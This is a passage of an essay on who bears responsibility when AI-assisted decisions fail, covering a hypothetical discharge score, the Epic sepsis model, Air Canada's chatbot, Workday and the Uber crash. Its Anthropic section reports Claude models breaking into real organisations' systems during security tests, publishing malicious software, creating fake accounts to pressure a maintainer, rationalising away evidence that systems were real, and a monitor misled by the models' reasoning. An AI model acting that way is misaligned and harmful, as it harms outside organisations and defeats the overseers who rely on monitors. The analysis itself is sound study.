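The clinician's name is on the discharge form, so he is the obvious person to blame. Madeleine Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car is built to absorb the force of a crash, the human nearest to a failure can absorb the blame for a whole system that he barely controlled. Porter and colleagues describe a legal version, the "liability sink", which arises partly because the nearest person is often the easiest to sue.

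Organisations create crumple zones when they make someone the final safeguard without enabling him to be one. Porter and colleagues suggest four criteria for an appropriate role: it should be clearly described, suit the context, be achievable with the support available, and not conflict with the person's other duties. Suppose the hospital tells clinicians to "verify every score" without explaining what verifying involves. A clinician has four minutes per patient and no information about the score's errors, and his manager complains when he keeps green patients in. The instruction fails at least three of the criteria.

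Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, similarly argues that a "human in the loop", who oversees a system's decisions and takes responsibility for them, needs to understand the system, weigh the moral and legal considerations in each case, and have enough time. If nobody understands how the system reached a result, the overseer cannot justify it and can at best explain why people were using the system.

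Porter and colleagues report one proposal for protecting clinicians: until lawmakers revise product liability for AI, hospitals should use only tools that present information and avoid those that make recommendations. This would make it clearer that clinicians decide, but it would not necessarily give them more control, because a risk figure alone can also sway them. Patients would also lose out if the recommendations were better than the clinicians' judgement.

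The person closest to the failure is sometimes partly at fault. Porter and colleagues accept that the safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 was negligent, but object to her alone carrying criminal liability. The clinicians whom Lang, Kostick-Quenet and Smith (2025) interviewed in *Should Physicians Take the Rap?* themselves agreed that physicians are responsible for using opaque tools. It does not follow that physicians are responsible for everything that goes wrong with the tools. Lang and colleagues find it strange to blame a doctor entirely on the grounds that he collaborated with a program, since collaboration suggests that only part of the failure was his.

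### Agency laundering

People higher up can also use a system to avoid answering for their own decisions. Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham call this "agency laundering". Lang and colleagues illustrate it with Ezio Di Nucci's example of a hospital that decides to allocate scarce resources by a lottery weighted for fairness and has software make the draw. Di Nucci thinks the staff are as responsible for the result as if they had thrown darts at a weighted board. If they claimed to be blameless because a computer made the draw, they would be laundering their agency. A radiologist who defers to a more accurate program is in a different position, because he has not already decided what to do and is using the program to find out whether a tumour is malignant.

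Suppose the hospital's managers want to free twelve more beds a week and ask the company for a cut-off that will do it. When the daughter complains, they tell her that the algorithm rated her mother as low risk. This is true, but they chose what counted as low risk in order to free beds. To distinguish laundering from honest delegation, she could ask whether the managers had settled the question before the software ran, and whether they are offering its output in place of their own reasons. A hospital that chose the cut-off on medical grounds, and explains those grounds when she asks, is not laundering its decision.

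The same managers can also benefit from a crumple zone. They might tell the family that the software assessed the patient and tell an inquiry that the clinician made the final decision. They are then answerable both for the bed policy and for misleading people who were entitled to an explanation.

### Proposals for sharing responsibility

Lang and colleagues think opaque medical tools leave some responsibility that belongs to nobody, and propose that the people involved voluntarily take it on. They divide it by task:

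- The hospital and its clinicians explain the tool's recommendations to patients and answer for harm after it has happened.
- The company and its engineers anticipate where errors will occur and correct the tool when it fails.

In their example of the radiologist whose patient dies, the radiologist would tell the patient that he relied on a tool that rarely makes mistakes, that this caused grave harm, and that he is sorry. The hospital might help with the family's costs, and the engineers would use the error to improve the program.

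Lang and colleagues do not think these people are to blame for the error, so they need a reason why these people should accept responsibility. They point out that everyone involved chose to make or use the tool knowing that it would sometimes fail in ways nobody could explain. They also borrow Shlomo Cohen's idea of "forced supererogation", a situation in which someone must do either something especially praiseworthy or something wrong but blameless. On this view, it would be wrong for the radiologist to refuse responsibility, but he would not be blameworthy.

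This is hard to accept, because a clinician who refuses to speak to the daughter knows what he is doing and could easily do otherwise. If his refusal is wrong, he seems to be to blame. Kiener's strict answerability avoids this difficulty by making answering an ordinary obligation.

The division of tasks is also too neat. Lang and colleagues mention a New York hospital that mistakenly discharged a 12-year-old boy in 2012, shortly before he died of sepsis. The hospital made the correction itself by introducing a new discharge policy with additional checklists. Lang and colleagues think it owed this to the boy and his family as well as to future patients. With the discharge score, the company can retrain the model, but only the hospital can find out which patients rated green died at home, so neither can correct the score properly without the other.

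Buddeberg looks beyond individual failures, drawing on Iris Marion Young, who studied exploited workers. Young thought the usual "liability model" of responsibility lets people off too easily, because they can say they did not know, were working for somebody else, or were powerless against competition. She adds a "social connection model", in which everyone who takes part in an unjust system, or benefits from it, shares responsibility for changing it. What each person should do depends on her position and power. Even the victims have a share, because they have the knowledge and motivation to press for change. Buddeberg applies this to AI, including the poor conditions of many workers who prepare its training data. She also takes from Karl-Otto Apel the idea that people are jointly responsible for noticing problems and making sure somebody gets the task of solving them.

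Suppose frail people who live alone often die after leaving hospital because the region has too few visiting nurses. Even a perfectly accurate score would not fix the shortage, and no engineer caused it. Young's model explains why the hospital, the company, the health authorities and patients' families should all push for more nurses. But the daughter cannot use it to determine who should answer for her mother's death, and Buddeberg means it to supplement individual responsibility.

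When everyone shares a duty, it may be that nobody carries it out. Thompson proposes appointing particular people to look for faults in how an organisation works. If they don't, it is clear whom to blame, even when the resulting disaster has many causes. They need to be independent and to know the organisation well, but the people who know it best tend to have friends there. At the hospital, this could be a safety officer who reports to the board, has no ties to the department that bought the score, and receives a monthly count of deaths among green patients.

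### Who answers for what in the discharge case

Porter and colleagues propose a diagram that connects each person or institution to the decisions, actions, omissions and consequences they are responsible for. For each connection, they ask whether the responsibility is causal, legal, moral or part of a role. They illustrate the method with an imaginary collision between a crewless ship and a crewed one. They use "accountability" more narrowly than it is used here, to mean deserving responses such as resentment and blame.

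On one account of causation, something is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Suppose the woman's illness, the green label, the clinician's failure to ask about her home and the lack of a follow-up call were together enough to cause her death, but would not have been enough if any one had been missing. Then all four were causes. To find out who is to blame, we also need to know what people controlled and knew, and what they had led others to expect.

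The table covers the case where the engineers told their managers that nobody had tested the score on people over 85 who live alone. The managers left this out of the manual because they feared losing sales. The hospital never checked the score on its own patients, and the clinician assumed that the score took the woman's home into account.

| | Controlled | Knew | Promised | Must answer for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
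| Model's designer (the engineers) | The data, the tests and what the score predicts | That nobody had tested it on this group | Honest test results to their managers | The missing test, and keeping quiet once the warning disappeared |
| Company's managers | The release, the manual and the advertising | What the engineers had told them | A reliable guide to discharge for all adult patients | Selling the score for an untested group and concealing this |
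| Hospital | The purchase, local checks, training and follow-up | That a score developed elsewhere can fail on its own patients | A dependable tool to clinicians, and safe care to patients | Telling staff to depend on a score it had not checked |
| Clinician | This discharge | That the patient was frail and lived alone, but not that the score was untested for her | His own judgement to the patient | Not asking who would look after her |

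The managers are the most blameworthy, because they knew about the problem, could have delayed the release or printed the warning, and made a promise they had no grounds for. The engineers were right to report the missing test, but they may still be at fault if they saw the final manual and said nothing. The hospital can complain that the managers misled it, but that does not excuse its failure to check the score on its own patients, which it could have done without the company's help. The clinician made a smaller mistake under worse conditions, but the patient had trusted him personally.

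The managers' guilt does not excuse the clinician. If the engineers had hidden the missing test from their managers, the engineers would bear much of the blame. In either case, the company owes the hospital a corrected score, even if everyone involved has since resigned.

### Building on another company's model

Suppose the company replaces its score with an assistant that reads a patient's notes and recommends whether to discharge the patient. It builds the assistant on a general-purpose language model that it rents from another developer. The developer trains the model and decides when to change it, but may never have heard of the hospital. The company writes the assistant's instructions and chooses which records the assistant receives, but cannot inspect the model's training data. The hospital decides what the assistant is allowed to do.

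Knowledge is divided in the same way. The developer may know that its model tends to agree with whatever a question suggests. The company knows that it asks the model, "Is this patient ready to go home?" Together, the tendency and the wording could produce too many recommendations to discharge, but neither firm knows enough to see the danger. Regardless of the other's failure, the developer should answer for not telling its customers about the tendency, and the company should answer for not testing its wording on real cases.

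Updates cause a similar problem. If the company tests the assistant in January and the developer changes the model in March, the January results may no longer apply. The developer owes its customers notice of the change, the company has to repeat the tests, and the hospital needs to be able to suspend the assistant until the company has finished testing.

On Nickel's account, a developer that advertises its model for clinical decisions takes on some responsibility for how the model performs in them. If the developer's terms prohibit medical use, a company that ignores them takes on most of that responsibility. But if the developer knows that hundreds of hospitals are using the model this way and keeps collecting their fees, the prohibition does little to excuse the developer.

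Each organisation may try to pass the checking on to the next. The developer's terms require the company to verify the model's outputs, the company's contract requires the hospital to do so, and the hospital tells the clinician, who is the least able to do it. These contracts create a moral crumple zone. Da Silva (2022), replying to List in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, argues that agreements to transfer liability can plausibly fill a responsibility gap only by applying independently justified principles of group responsibility. This is a reason to doubt that such contracts settle the moral question. A contract may determine who pays the woman's family, but the company would still have to answer for instructions it never tested.

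## What practitioners could foresee and control in two documented failures

The discharge case is invented, so it was easy to say who knew what. After a real failure, someone has to find out, often from records that belong to the people who may be at fault. Two failures have enough published evidence to try this. In one, a tool that hundreds of American hospitals had adopted turned out to predict sepsis poorly. In the other, language models made by the AI company Anthropic broke into real computer systems during security tests.

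### The Epic sepsis model

More than half of American hospitals and health systems use electronic records software from Epic Systems. In 2018 Epic released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic developed the model with data on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

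*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores of Epic's sepsis model with what happened to 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7 per cent. At an alert threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of these cases. It also raised alerts in 6,971 stays, almost one in five. Only 843 of those stays involved sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case.

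The researchers also used the area under the curve, the usual measure of how well a model ranks patients regardless of the threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen stay with sepsis than to a randomly chosen stay without it. Guessing would achieve 0.5. The model achieved 0.63, whereas Epic's information sheet reported between 0.76 and 0.83.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic counted patients as having sepsis if a hospital billed for it, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as one of its inputs, so it could do well in Epic's tests by identifying patients whom clinicians already suspected of having sepsis. A commentary, *When the algorithm passes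 the test but fails the patient* (2026), gives figures consistent with this explanation. The model's reported accuracy of 87 per cent fell to 63 per cent on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53 per cent on data from before they ordered a blood culture.

Epic disputed the Michigan results. In a statement reported in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company argued that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients. It said that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses on the ward, and that each health system has to find its own. Epic also said that customers had "complete transparency" into the model, and that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

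The point about thresholds is only a partial answer, because raising the threshold reduces false alarms but can't reduce the share of cases missed, which was already two-thirds. Flagging the 183 patients who had not received antibiotics in time was a real benefit, but there was only one such patient for every 38 alerts. On transparency, Singh told ContagionLive that without independent evaluation, it is hard to know how far to trust a confidential information sheet.

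### What hospitals could check, and what Epic changed

A hospital could test Epic's formula without understanding it, by comparing the model's past scores with a list of the patients who turned out to have sepsis. Some problems were visible even without an analysis. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, within a month of its first COVID-19 admission, after nurses said there were too many. The model may have become less accurate as the mix of patients changed, or the alerts may have been accurate but too frequent for an overstretched staff. In either case, the hospital could notice the problem and switch the alerts off.

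Hospitals also had a reason to test the model on their own patients, because its performance varied with the patient population. Researchers at Michigan and two other universities found that it did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses (University of Michigan, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). Yet health systems commonly adopt such tools without checking them locally, as Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. A small hospital may have no one who can do the analysis, but it could still ask Epic for results from similar hospitals before turning on the alerts.

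Epic released a second version in November 2022. It defines sepsis by clinical criteria, and Epic can tune it to each hospital's past patients. Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had switched to the new version, and ran the old one in the background. All figures in the table are areas under the curve, except those in the last column.

| | Epic's own tests | Michigan, 2021 | Four health systems, 2026 | Flagged patients who had sepsis, 2026 |
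|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 | 0.65–0.84 | 7–14% |
| Version 2 | 0.83–0.86 | – | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |

The new version did better at every site, and this time the results supported Epic's own figures, but false alarms are still a problem. The last column assumes that each hospital sets its threshold to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases. Even at the best site, 74 per cent of the patients flagged at that setting did not have sepsis. The threshold needed to catch 60 per cent ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so Epic was right that hospitals must find their own. A hospital can do so only by measuring the results on its own patients, which many did not do.

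### Whose expectation the sepsis model disappointed

Nickel would start with who invited whom to rely on the tool. Epic offered it to hospitals and backed it with an accuracy figure, and a hospital that turned on the alerts invited its clinicians to act on them. Everyone wanted the tool to warn about patients whose condition staff had not yet recognised, and Epic itself described this as the model's purpose. The accuracy figure measured performance on an easier task, so a hospital can complain that Epic misled it even though the figure was correct. Clinicians can make a similar complaint against a hospital that passed the tool on without testing it.

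Ryan and Hatherley would direct the same complaints to the same people, but they would not describe anyone's attitude to the model as trust. The accuracy data have no bearing on the disagreement over whether to call it trust.

The data count against a responsibility gap. Version 1 was a formula with fixed coefficients, so anyone with the records could measure its errors before any alert reached a ward. The Michigan researchers could not have explained why it missed a particular patient, but they could show that it missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis, which was enough to decide whether to use it. A better model could also have been built. The 2026 commentary contrasts Epic's model with TREWS, a system that Johns Hopkins developed with nurses and intensive-care doctors, and whose use was associated with fewer sepsis deaths in a trial at several hospitals. The two systems differ in too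 many ways to attribute the better results to any one difference, but the comparison makes it harder to describe Epic's result as bad luck.

On Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's view, then, Epic is to blame for its earlier choice of what to count as sepsis, and the hospitals for their earlier choice to start using the model without a local check. It is much less clear that anyone is indirectly to blame for a death. Wong, Otles and colleagues measured the model's accuracy, not its effect on patients. A patient whom the model missed was no worse off than in a hospital without it, unless the lack of an alert reassured someone. The same fact matters on Kiener's view, under which people have to answer only for harms they contributed to.

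A green label reassures clinicians explicitly, but when a tool only raises alarms, the absence of an alert reassures them if they believe the tool catches most cases. A family whose relative died of sepsis without an alert would therefore need to know what the hospital had told staff about the tool. If a nurse ignored a correct alert, the family should also ask how many false alerts she had seen that week. Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13 per cent of the model's alerts in 2023, according to the commentary.

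A hospital that adopted the model in 2018 had a partial excuse, because it had little to go on besides Epic's figures. That excuse became much weaker in June 2021, when the Michigan results appeared, and weaker again when Epic replaced the model. Even so, Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 health care organisations still used version 1, while 95 used version 2. Some may have good grounds for keeping version 1, which reached 0.84 at one of the sites in the 2026 study, but a hospital can't know whether it performs that well on its own patients unless it has checked.

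### Claude models in real systems

The sepsis model performed one narrow task, and people could measure how often it erred. An AI agent that chooses its own next steps is harder to test this way, and Anthropic's incidents show what can go wrong as a result.

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can hack. It gives the model a fictional scenario and asks it to retrieve a piece of information from another machine, without prescribing a method. For these tests, the company removes the safeguards that normally stop its Claude models from hacking, so that it can measure what they can do. An outside firm, Irregular, built the test environments in question. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the environments were connected to the internet because of what Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*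 (2026) calls a misunderstanding between the two firms. According to CyberScoop, Irregular has said that it provided the access "unintentionally" and that some OpenAI models were also affected.

Four Claude models got into the systems of real organisations, in runs that lasted between about 10 and 34 hours:

- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Real systems installed it, and the model used what it gained to enter a security company's database.
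- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target.
- An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated organisation's system and stopped when it concluded that the system was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task.

Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents on July 30, 2026, after searching about 141,000 test runs. The organisations it had reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic found the fourth incident in August, in transcripts its first search had missed.

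### What the models' judgement contributed

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. It said the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise because they had been led to expect a simulation. Anthropic withdrew this diagnosis on September 9 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), writing that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

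Anthropic's researchers restarted the models from various points in the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Early in its run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real, and then persuaded itself that it was not. When the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged that it might do harm but mostly continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the task's history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

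Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed that the attack was allowed, and almost never questioned this. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. The research model had stopped by itself, but it carried on in most of the reruns, so its restraint may have been luck. Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned about the evidence in a biased way and pursued their task recklessly.

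A separate incident supports the view that the false statement about the internet was not the whole explanation. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes tests in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The Institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a connection that was supposed to be closed cannot explain this behaviour. The Institute found no real-world harm.

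These experiments partly test List's condition that a responsible agent must respond to moral reasons. Opus 4.7 passed in part, since it responded to evidence about permission. Mythos 5 did worse, because its actions do not seem to have depended on its repeatedly stated belief that it was in a simulation. That is a reason to doubt that it was a responsible agent, though people also rationalise and we blame them for it.

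### What Anthropic accepted as its own failing

Anthropic wrote in July that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is a promise about repairs but not an admission of fault. It also described its review as a blameless postmortem, an inquiry into causes rather than culprits. Later documents went further. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from August 31, calls the incidents partly a failure of operational security. The company had relied on the set-up of the test environment as its only layer of defence, and had overlooked tests run by outside firms when it worked to improve security that spring.

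The September assessment also describes a choice about training. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on deliberately impossible tasks, which rewarded it only if it accepted failure and did not try to get round the obstacle. The other trained without these tasks and was also penalised for asking unnecessary questions. This second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the range Anthropic was used to, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic chose it. The company now calls dropping the tasks "a mistake stemming from imperfect information" and thinks it probably made the model behave worse. Checks before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe.

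The change of diagnosis also changes who is to blame. Irregular shares the fault if the problem was an open connection, since it built the environment, but Anthropic alone is at fault if the problem was the model's judgement, since nobody else trained it. The September account is therefore less convenient for Anthropic, which makes it somewhat more credible, though nearly all the evidence still comes from Anthropic. The company has engaged METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the incidents independently. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that it wants to be "publicly accountable" but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, and that it has begun to give a METR team the kind of access its employees have.

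### Discretion granted on purpose

Anthropic wants its models to have discretion. In its constitution for Claude, which sets out how the models should behave and why, it says that it generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules. Its reason, which resembles Hart's, is that rules can't anticipate every situation and following them rigidly may defeat their purpose. An earlier constitution was a list of separate principles. Anthropic says it now gives reasons as well, because to cope with new situations, models need to understand why they should behave in a certain way. The legal scholar Yuval Shany, in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, describes Anthropic's approach as a choice of broad standards over clear-cut rules, with implications well beyond drafting style.

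The constitution acknowledges that judgement is harder to predict and evaluate than rule-following. It says that rules make most sense when mistakes would have severe consequences, when individual judgement may not be robust enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. It also says that Anthropic is ultimately responsible for Claude, and that businesses that build products on Claude should take responsibility for ensuring that it is used appropriately in them.

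The security tests called for rules under the constitution's criteria, because a mistake could harm outsiders and Anthropic had already described milder forms of the same bad reasoning and recklessness in the reports it publishes with its models. Yet none of the instructions specified which systems the models were allowed to attack. In Dworkin's terms, their discretion was a hole without a ring of restrictions around it. The models were told that they had no internet access, but this only described their surroundings, so it prohibited nothing once it turned out to be false. Anthropic now asks outside testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still apply if a connection turns up.

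Rules would have helped, but perhaps not enough. Anthropic later simulated an exercise that the models could solve only by going beyond its stated limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Each time, the models first said they thought the situation was simulated, which it was, so the figures may overstate how often they would harm a real company.

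### Which facts decide between the views

These incidents support Matthias's argument better than the sepsis model does. No one could have predicted what Mythos 5 would do many hours into its task, and Anthropic could not find a single cause in the model's training. Supervision might have failed too. When Anthropic ran one of its automated monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. The monitor flagged about half of the actions when the reasoning was removed.

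The practitioners did not have to predict any of this to prevent it, which counts against a responsibility gap. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet, and it says that both firms could have checked every connection beforehand and watched the tests as they ran. On Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's view, this makes the firms indirectly to blame for the break-ins. Each firm's share of the blame depends on who had agreed to check the connection, which the word "misunderstanding" does not make clear. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a study in which researchers tried to make AI agents misbehave, distinguishes an agent's owner, who sets its permissions, from the provider of the underlying model. Here Anthropic provided the model and also wrote its instructions, so it cannot pass any of its blame to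 a customer.

The training decision is harder to judge. Anthropic had little evidence that the impossible tasks helped and some weak evidence that they did harm, so choosing the version its staff preferred was not obviously careless. A defender of responsibility gaps could say that this part of the failure was nobody's fault. But the same uncertainty makes the open connection harder to excuse, because a company that is unsure how a model will behave has more reason to make sure its test environment is sealed.

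Nickel's account explains what the two firms owed each other, since each relied on the other to run the tests safely. It does not explain the complaint of the organisations whose systems the models entered, because those organisations had never given Claude authority over anything. Their claim rests, like the patient's, on the ordinary duty not to harm people. Kiener would add that Anthropic and Irregular would owe them an answer even if both had checked everything. To answer, the firms have to tell them why a model known to be reckless at times could reach their systems.

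## What courts and legislators have decided

Anthropic decided for itself how much to publish about the break-ins, but when someone sues, a judge decides what a company must answer for and usually gives reasons. Those reasons show how institutions assign accountability for delegated decisions, but they do not prove who deserves blame.

### An airline and its chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying their ticket. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because it did not accept applications made after travel. The chatbot's answer had included a link to a page with the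 correct policy.

Moffatt took the airline to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, that it carelessly made a false or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

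Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers understood the airline to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He regarded the chatbot as part of the website, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars. Of this, 650.88 was the difference between the ticket price and the bereavement fare, and the rest was interest and tribunal fees.

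The Air Canada case resembles one Nickel imagined in 2013, in which an airline disowns sales made by its automated ticket seller. The outcome is also what his later account would suggest. Air Canada put the chatbot on its site to answer customers' questions, so it could not treat the answers as somebody else's.

The finding of negligence rests on little evidence, however. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, and Rivers did not examine its testing. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have escaped liability for negligence, even if it misled its customer just as badly. The decision does not bind other courts, and Hedley (2024), in a message to a lawyers' mailing list titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision that analyses the problem only superficially.

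A year before the tribunal's decision, an Air Canada employee admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot's words were misleading and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could correct the chatbot. Such a response is part of what Kiener thinks people owe after a failure. The tribunal then ordered the airline to pay Moffatt. It did not need to find out who had built or approved the chatbot, because Moffatt's claim was only against the airline.

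### A software supplier as the employer's agent

In February 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, which supplies recruitment software, rather than the employers that use it. He alleged that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use the software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 12:55 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. Workday answered that it only sells software, and that the laws he relied on apply to employers.

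In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let most of the case go ahead. The federal laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Lin held that a supplier can be an agent if employers delegate to it something they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. At this stage she had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true. He alleged that Workday's software did more than apply the employers' criteria "in a rote way", because it recommended some candidates and rejected others.

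Not every supplier is an agent under this test. The legal blog Law and the Workplace (2024) explains that Lin excluded a company that sells spreadsheet software, even if an employer uses it to filter applicants in a discriminatory way, because the spreadsheet has no part in determining whom to hire. This is nearly Hart's distinction between applying a clear rule and exercising discretion. If a similar test applied to hospitals, a company that chose the cut-off for a green label could count as the hospital's agent, but a company whose program merely listed the patients who met the hospital's own criteria could not.

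Lin saw no reason to treat a delegated task differently because software performs it. In an earlier case, a firm that ran employers' pension benefits had used mortality tables that gave men higher payments than women. Lin wrote that, under Workday's argument, the firm could have escaped liability by selling the employers an automated system that did the same calculations.

Lin also asked Workday's lawyer about a supplier that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without telling the employers. The employers would not be liable for intentional discrimination, since they did not know. If the law did not cover the supplier either, nobody would be liable. Lin called this "the very gap" that the rule about agents is meant to close. It is not a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, because the supplier is plainly to blame. So there may be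 no liable party because of how legislators wrote a statute, and the lack of one is not evidence that nobody deserves blame.

Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (May 2025) allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age claim. Workday argued that nobody could belong to this group because it does not recommend or screen out applicants. Lin pointed to Workday's Candidate Skills Match tool, which compares an application with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She held that software can participate in a decision even if it cannot reject anyone automatically. The discharge score's green label participates in the discharge decision in much the same way.

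Workday has since lost several attempts to narrow the case:

- It argued that federal age law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, which is when a policy that looks neutral falls more heavily on one group. HR Dive, a trade publication, describes how Lin rejected part of Workday's reasoning. In July 2026 she refused to let the company appeal at once, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a timeline of the case.
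- It argued that under California law its liability had to depend on its customers' liability. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, report that Lin disagreed in June 2026. An agent is directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf.

Employers remain accountable for their own part in screening. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, notes that the rule about agents covers what Workday's AI does, but not screening by criteria the employer chose.

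Nobody has yet proved that the tools discriminate. The applicants asked in September 2026 to bring their claims as a class action, and Workday opposed this on 10 November. Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says in its filings that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. It also says the applicants describe the same rejections or silence from the 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and the nearly 500 that had not.

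That comparison is weaker than it looks, because most applications fail anyway. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, gives the applicants' figures for 2024, which come from a Workday witness: about 356 million applications through the software and 27 million job offers, or one offer for every 13 applications. With so few offers, a few people's experiences could not reveal a moderate bias. But the low rate of offers also makes it very hard for a rejected applicant to know whether the software made any difference, just as the daughter may never learn whether the green label did.

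Even if the applicants win, the verdict may not show that Workday deserves blame. Lin dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, and a company can be liable for disparate impact without intending it. Whether Workday deserves blame depends largely on what it knew about its tools and how it responded. Its own bias tests would help answer that, but Law360 reports that Workday does not have to hand them over because attorney-client privilege protects them. The applicants could therefore win damages without getting an explanation.

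### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to watch the road and take over if the software failed. In 2019, a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide. In 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

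The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated the crash, also placed primary responsibility on the driver. It found that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not provided for people who cross the road away from a crossing. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. It had also reduced the crew from two people to one and did little to check that this person was paying attention. The board attributed Uber's failings to an inadequate safety culture and criticised Arizona for overseeing such tests too loosely.

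Nobody at Uber needed to foresee this particular accident to prevent it. A person who watches a car drive itself for hours is likely to stop concentrating, and a second crew member or regular checks would have reduced the danger. On Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's view, the people who made these decisions are indirectly to blame for Herzberg's death, unless they had an excuse that the investigators missed.

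Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the legal process relied on too narrow an idea of control because it concentrated on the person who could have braked. Uber had chosen to test features on public roads before they were safe, and Arizona's authorities had allowed this because they wanted to attract technology companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci conclude that both appear to share the blame, and that both owe Herzberg's relatives and the public an explanation of their choices.

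The criminal case does not contradict them. Prosecutors bring charges when they think they can prove a specific crime, so declining to charge a company does not mean it did nothing wrong. But the outcome made Vasquez a moral crumple zone, as the only person to face punishment.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. A criminal court punished the driver, and an agency with no power to award money or punish anyone explained the crash. Someone who looked only at the criminal case would conclude that the driver was responsible, but the settlement alone might suggest that Uber was.

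### California's rule about autonomous AI

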